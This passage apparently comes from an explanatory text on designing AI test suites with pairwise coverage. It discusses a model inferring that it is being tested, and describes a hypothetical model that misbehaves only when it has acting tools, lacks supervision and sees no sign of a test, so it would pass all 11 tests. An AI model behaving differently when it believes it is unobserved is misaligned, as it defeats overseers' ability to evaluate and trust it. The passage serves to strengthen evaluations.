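Whether the situation looks like a test is therefore another dimension, and the array never varies it if every test looks like one. Adding it as a yes-or-no dimension need not increase the number of tests. The same 11 tests still cover every pair if tests 2, 4, 7 and 8 look like ordinary use and the other seven look like tests. The tester can't set the value directly, though, because it depends on what the model infers from its surroundings, and the model may infer that it is being tested even when the designers think the test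 is realistic.

Covering pairs would not be enough here either. Of the four realistic tests, only test 7 gives the model acting tools, and there a person approves every action. Only test 8 runs without approval, and its model has no tools. A model that misbehaves only when it has acting tools, no supervision and no sign of a test would pass all 11 tests, so that combination also has to be added by hand.
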